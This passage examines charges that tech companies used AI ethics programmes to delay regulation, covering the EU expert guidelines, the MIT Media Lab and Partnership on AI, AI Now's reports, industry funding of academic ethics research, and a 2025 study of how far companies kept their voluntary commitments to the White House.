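Metzinger called this ethics washing. He told a conference of university leaders that companies cultivated ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation, and that "you find [this] everywhere right now" (Times Higher Education, 2019, in *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation*). Although he considered the guidelines the best in the world, he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" in an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *“Ethics washing” made in Europe*. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with him on some proposed text, shared his disappointment (Haggstrom, 2019, in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*).

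The same experts also had to recommend laws. In November 2018 they paused that work because they feared the guidelines would be late, so for several months discussion of ethics did displace discussion of law. Klöver and Fanta pointed out that this suited the companies, but did not show that the companies had caused it.

Academics, rather than industry, pressed for one of the deletions. The group removed an early draft's section on long-term risks, including AI systems that become independent of people, after Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw. Floridi had recently agreed to join Google's short-lived external council, but many researchers with no link to Google also thought such risks unrealistic.

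Some of the red lines later became law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans social scoring, restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. The Act does not cover military AI. Its preamble cites the 2019 guidelines, which supports the view that voluntary work can help lead to law. But people waited five years for protections that Metzinger and Bergmann had proposed before the guidelines came out. The European case suggests that ethics work may have delayed regulation but did not prevent it.

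### MIT and the Partnership on AI

Ochigame had spent 14 months in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, under the lab's director, Joichi Ito. Ochigame left in August 2019, after Ito admitted taking money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and published the essay that December.

In Ochigame's view, a government can leave companies to their own principles, require technical changes that cost them little, or restrict or ban a technology. Companies accept the first two, Ochigame argues, and AI ethics helps them offer these in place of a ban. Microsoft, for example, lobbied for a Washington state law that would require facial recognition to be tested for bias, while cities elsewhere were banning the technology. Large companies may even prefer a mild law to none, because they can afford specialists to comply with it.

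This version of the charge is stronger than the claim that companies opposed all regulation. It explains how Intel could ask for regulatory oversight in 2017 and still want governments to encourage innovation. It is also harder to refute, since a company that supports a law may only be trying to avoid a stricter one.

Ochigame's main evidence concerns a California law that would end cash bail and expand the use of software to assess defendants before trial. In November 2018 the Partnership on AI's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement for the state's Judicial Council, writing that there was "room to impact this legislation". Ochigame and three colleagues opposed the software altogether, and objected that the draft statement treated bias as a technical fault that better data could fix. The software relies on records of arrests and convictions, which are poor evidence of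 what people have done because they also reflect whom the police choose to stop. One of the four wrote that no nonprofit had "any power" in the Partnership.

The staff then added that many experts thought courts could never justly detain people on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a "meek concession", which the big companies could easily accept because they did not sell such software. But according to one of the Partnership's researchers, its April 2019 report also set requirements that no available tool met. A court that followed the report would have had to stop using the software to detain people, at least temporarily. The critics had some effect on the text, but they lost the argument for ending this use permanently, as a matter of principle.

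In private, Ito agreed with much of the criticism. He wrote to David Siegel, a hedge fund billionaire, that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say". In January 2019 Ito met Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair. Ochigame, who was present, recalls them discussing how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing", though they said their original intentions had been nobler. Neither man answered The Intercept's requests for comment.

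If this account is right, the founders did not plan a deception in 2016, but by 2019 at least one of them thought the result resembled one. Ito had written before the meeting that the Partnership was "just taking the trajectory that these things take", and the lab remained a member.

### Whether anyone could stop a product

The AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, raised the problem of enforcement before critics began to talk about ethics washing. It grew out of a July 2016 symposium led by Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google. The institute says 100 experts discussed inequality, labour, ethics and health care at the event, which the Obama White House helped to organise. Its first report, in 2016, summarised their discussions and made recommendations.

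In the *AI Now 2017 Report*, Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues (2017) observed that nobody tracked whether companies followed their ethical codes, or whether following a code changed a system's effects on people. They warned of "greenwashing", in which companies would use ethical AI as marketing. They also wanted courts, schools and other public agencies to stop using "black box" systems, which outsiders cannot examine. In its summary of the recommendations, *Let's begin by removing 'black box' algorithms from core public agencies*, the AI Now Institute asked who would decide what counted as the common good in voluntary codes.

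Crawford and Whittaker helped write the 2017 report, and *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) still listed their company posts. Microsoft, Google and DeepMind had paid part of the institute's costs, according to The Intercept. So people on the companies' payrolls wrote some of the sharpest early criticism of corporate ethics, which counts against the idea that company money simply buys silence. However, Whittaker left Google in 2019 after saying that it had told her to give up her work at AI Now. Google denied retaliating against her.

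AI Now was right that most of the programmes lacked enforcement power. Google's external council could only advise, DeepMind's health reviewers could only publish their findings, and Access Now resigned from the Partnership because it saw no change in the companies' attitude. But Microsoft's Aether committee helped to stop some sales, and Google cited its principles as one reason for withdrawing from a Pentagon contract. In both cases, the company's executives had the final say and could decide differently next time.

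Wagner suggested six conditions for telling serious programmes from empty ones. The people running a serious programme would:

- involve outsiders early and regularly;
- accept independent oversight;
- explain how they reach decisions;
- justify their choice of values;
- avoid treating ethics as a substitute for legal rights;
- say what happens when their commitments conflict with the law.

None of Wagner's six conditions requires the power to stop a product, so a company could meet them all and still sell whatever it liked. The conditions mainly test whether the public has reason to trust a programme. DeepMind's health panel, which published its findings, would do better on them than Microsoft's Aether committee, which helped to stop sales.

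### Company money for academic ethics

Companies also paid for much of the academic research on these questions. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compared this with the conduct of tobacco companies, which began funding research in 1954 to look responsible and cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer.

They examined the computer science departments of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They searched research professors' published CVs and websites for records of money from any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and OpenAI. Professors counted as working on ethics if they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. The percentages in the table leave out professors who had published too little information.

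| Group | Professors | Had grants or awards from the companies | Had any financial tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| AI ethics | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 97% figure includes professors whose only financial tie may have been a single internship or a scholarship many years earlier. It also leaves out 16 ethics professors with missing information. If none of them had ties, the share with any tie would fall from 97% to 65%, and the share with grants or awards from 58% to 39%.

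Professors who wrote about ethics were also no more likely than other AI professors to have received grants or awards from the companies. The count shows that company money was common throughout the field, with little sign that companies singled out ethics. This is still a problem if governments want advice on AI from people with no ties to the companies, because these universities had so few of them.

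Abdalla and Abdalla also searched the journals Nature and Science for commentary on AI's social effects. They found 17 articles by academics or people in industry, and 10 of them had at least one author with a financial tie to the companies.

They did not compare the conclusions of academics with and without company money, so they could not measure the money's effect. They also did not claim to know the companies' intentions. The tobacco industry's motives became public only through lawsuits, and no comparable case had made the technology companies' internal documents public. They argued that funding can influence researchers without anyone intending it, because people who need grants tend to choose questions that funders like. They noted that Google had applied the same reasoning to a critic when it dismissed a watchdog's research because Oracle, which had an incentive to hurt Google, paid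 for it.

In 2019 the Technical University of Munich caused a public argument by accepting a $7.5 million gift from Facebook for a centre on AI ethics. Metzinger said that nobody believed Facebook was sincere. Christoph Lütge, the centre's head, replied that the centre had no obligation to the company and that "what counts for ethics is the outcome". Magnus Rattray, a data scientist at the University of Manchester, preferred that technology companies pay tax and let governments fund such centres.

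Academics had another source of money. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund began in January 2017 with $27 million, and the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center ran its main programmes. The Knight Foundation contributed, but most of the money came from the technology investors Reid Hoffman and Pierre Omidyar. The research firm Caribou Digital (2022), which evaluated the fund, reports that it had given about $23 million to 39 recipients for 42 projects by 2022. The $23 million was about three times Facebook's gift to Munich.

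The fund was only partly independent of the largest companies. None of them is known to have contributed to it, but Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board, and the fund's first director had led Google's public policy on AI. Ochigame and colleagues urged Ito to leave the Partnership, arguing that the fund gave the lab enough money to take a bold position. Ito stayed, so a lack of other money cannot have been the only reason academics remained close to the companies.

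### Replies to the critics

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, the legal scholar Bietti (2020) accepted that ethics washing was growing but warned against an overreaction, "ethics bashing". Some critics now treated moral philosophy as a public relations tool, a rival to political organising, or something too abstract for practical problems. Bietti argued that ethics is a method of inquiry that people can use to judge any policy, including a company's ethics board.

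A campaigner who wants to ban facial recognition, for instance, has to make an ethical argument about what is wrong with it even when it works equally well for everyone. Metzinger's red lines were also the work of a philosopher. But Bietti's reply defends ethics as a subject and does little to defend the companies' programmes, because someone could accept all of it and still want a regulator to replace every corporate ethics board.

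Harcourt, a philosopher at Oxford, warned of "us-washing", in which people blame AI to avoid blaming themselves. Employers told cashiers to smile long before anyone sold a friendly chatbot, and customers wanted both. This is a fair point about why such products exist, but it does not excuse a company for breaking a promise.

Insiders such as Eric Horvitz at Microsoft and Terah Lyons at the Partnership defended the programmes on more practical grounds, saying they influenced what companies did. Both had reason to defend their own work, but a published principle can help an employee who objects to a project, because managers then have to explain why the principle does not apply.

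### Motive and effect

The critics showed more about why companies supported ethics than about the results. They had good evidence of mixed motives, such as the worry about regulators in 2016 and Ito's and Suleyman's later doubts. Ochigame adds that Cynthia Dwork, lead author of a 2012 paper that helped found the study of fairness in algorithms, recalled that managers at Microsoft had encouraged this work because they wanted an advertising system "free of regulatory problems".

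A company's motive is a poor guide to whether its programme helped the public. Dwork had long cared about discrimination in advertising, and the research gave outsiders ways to measure it, regardless of what the managers wanted. DeepMind's founders seem to have been sincere about their ethics board, but it did almost nothing.

The critics needed to show that the companies' ethics programmes delayed or weakened laws. The interrupted talks and deleted red lines in Brussels come closest to showing this. The American evidence is weaker, because Congress had failed for years to pass a general privacy law before any company published AI principles. Ethics programmes may have given lawmakers another excuse for inaction, but they cannot have been its main cause.

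### Whether companies kept later promises

Critics also charged that companies did not change their conduct, and researchers have since found a way to check part of this claim. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which were to last until laws covered the same issues. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, and protect model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model.

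Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently, agreed on 76% of the answers, and settled the rest with their colleagues. The average score was 53%. The table shows the companies that had made commitments in the mid-2010s.

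| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon | 67% |
| Meta, formerly Facebook | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Apple | 13% |

Companies scored highest on promises that required little of them. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-made images and sound, but several companies earned full marks only because their models did not generate either. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had shared private information about risks with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average was 17%. Wang and colleagues also give 23% for that average, but this figure is inconsistent with their count.

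The companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams, which try to prevent misuse of their products, but only Google and Inflection published enough to show that they had given these teams the necessary authority or resources. Critics had already complained in 2017 that ethics programmes lacked power.

The scores do not directly measure conduct. Companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and they have good reason to keep some security measures secret. Apple had only five months to act before the scoring ended. A high score also does not prove that a promise changed anything, since OpenAI might have tested its models without promising to.

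Even so, an average of 53% suggests that voluntary promises are not always empty, though it gives governments little reason to rely on them. The commitments had one advantage over binding rules, since they remained in place after President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report six months after making such a promise, stating what they had done to keep it and whether they would have done so anyway.
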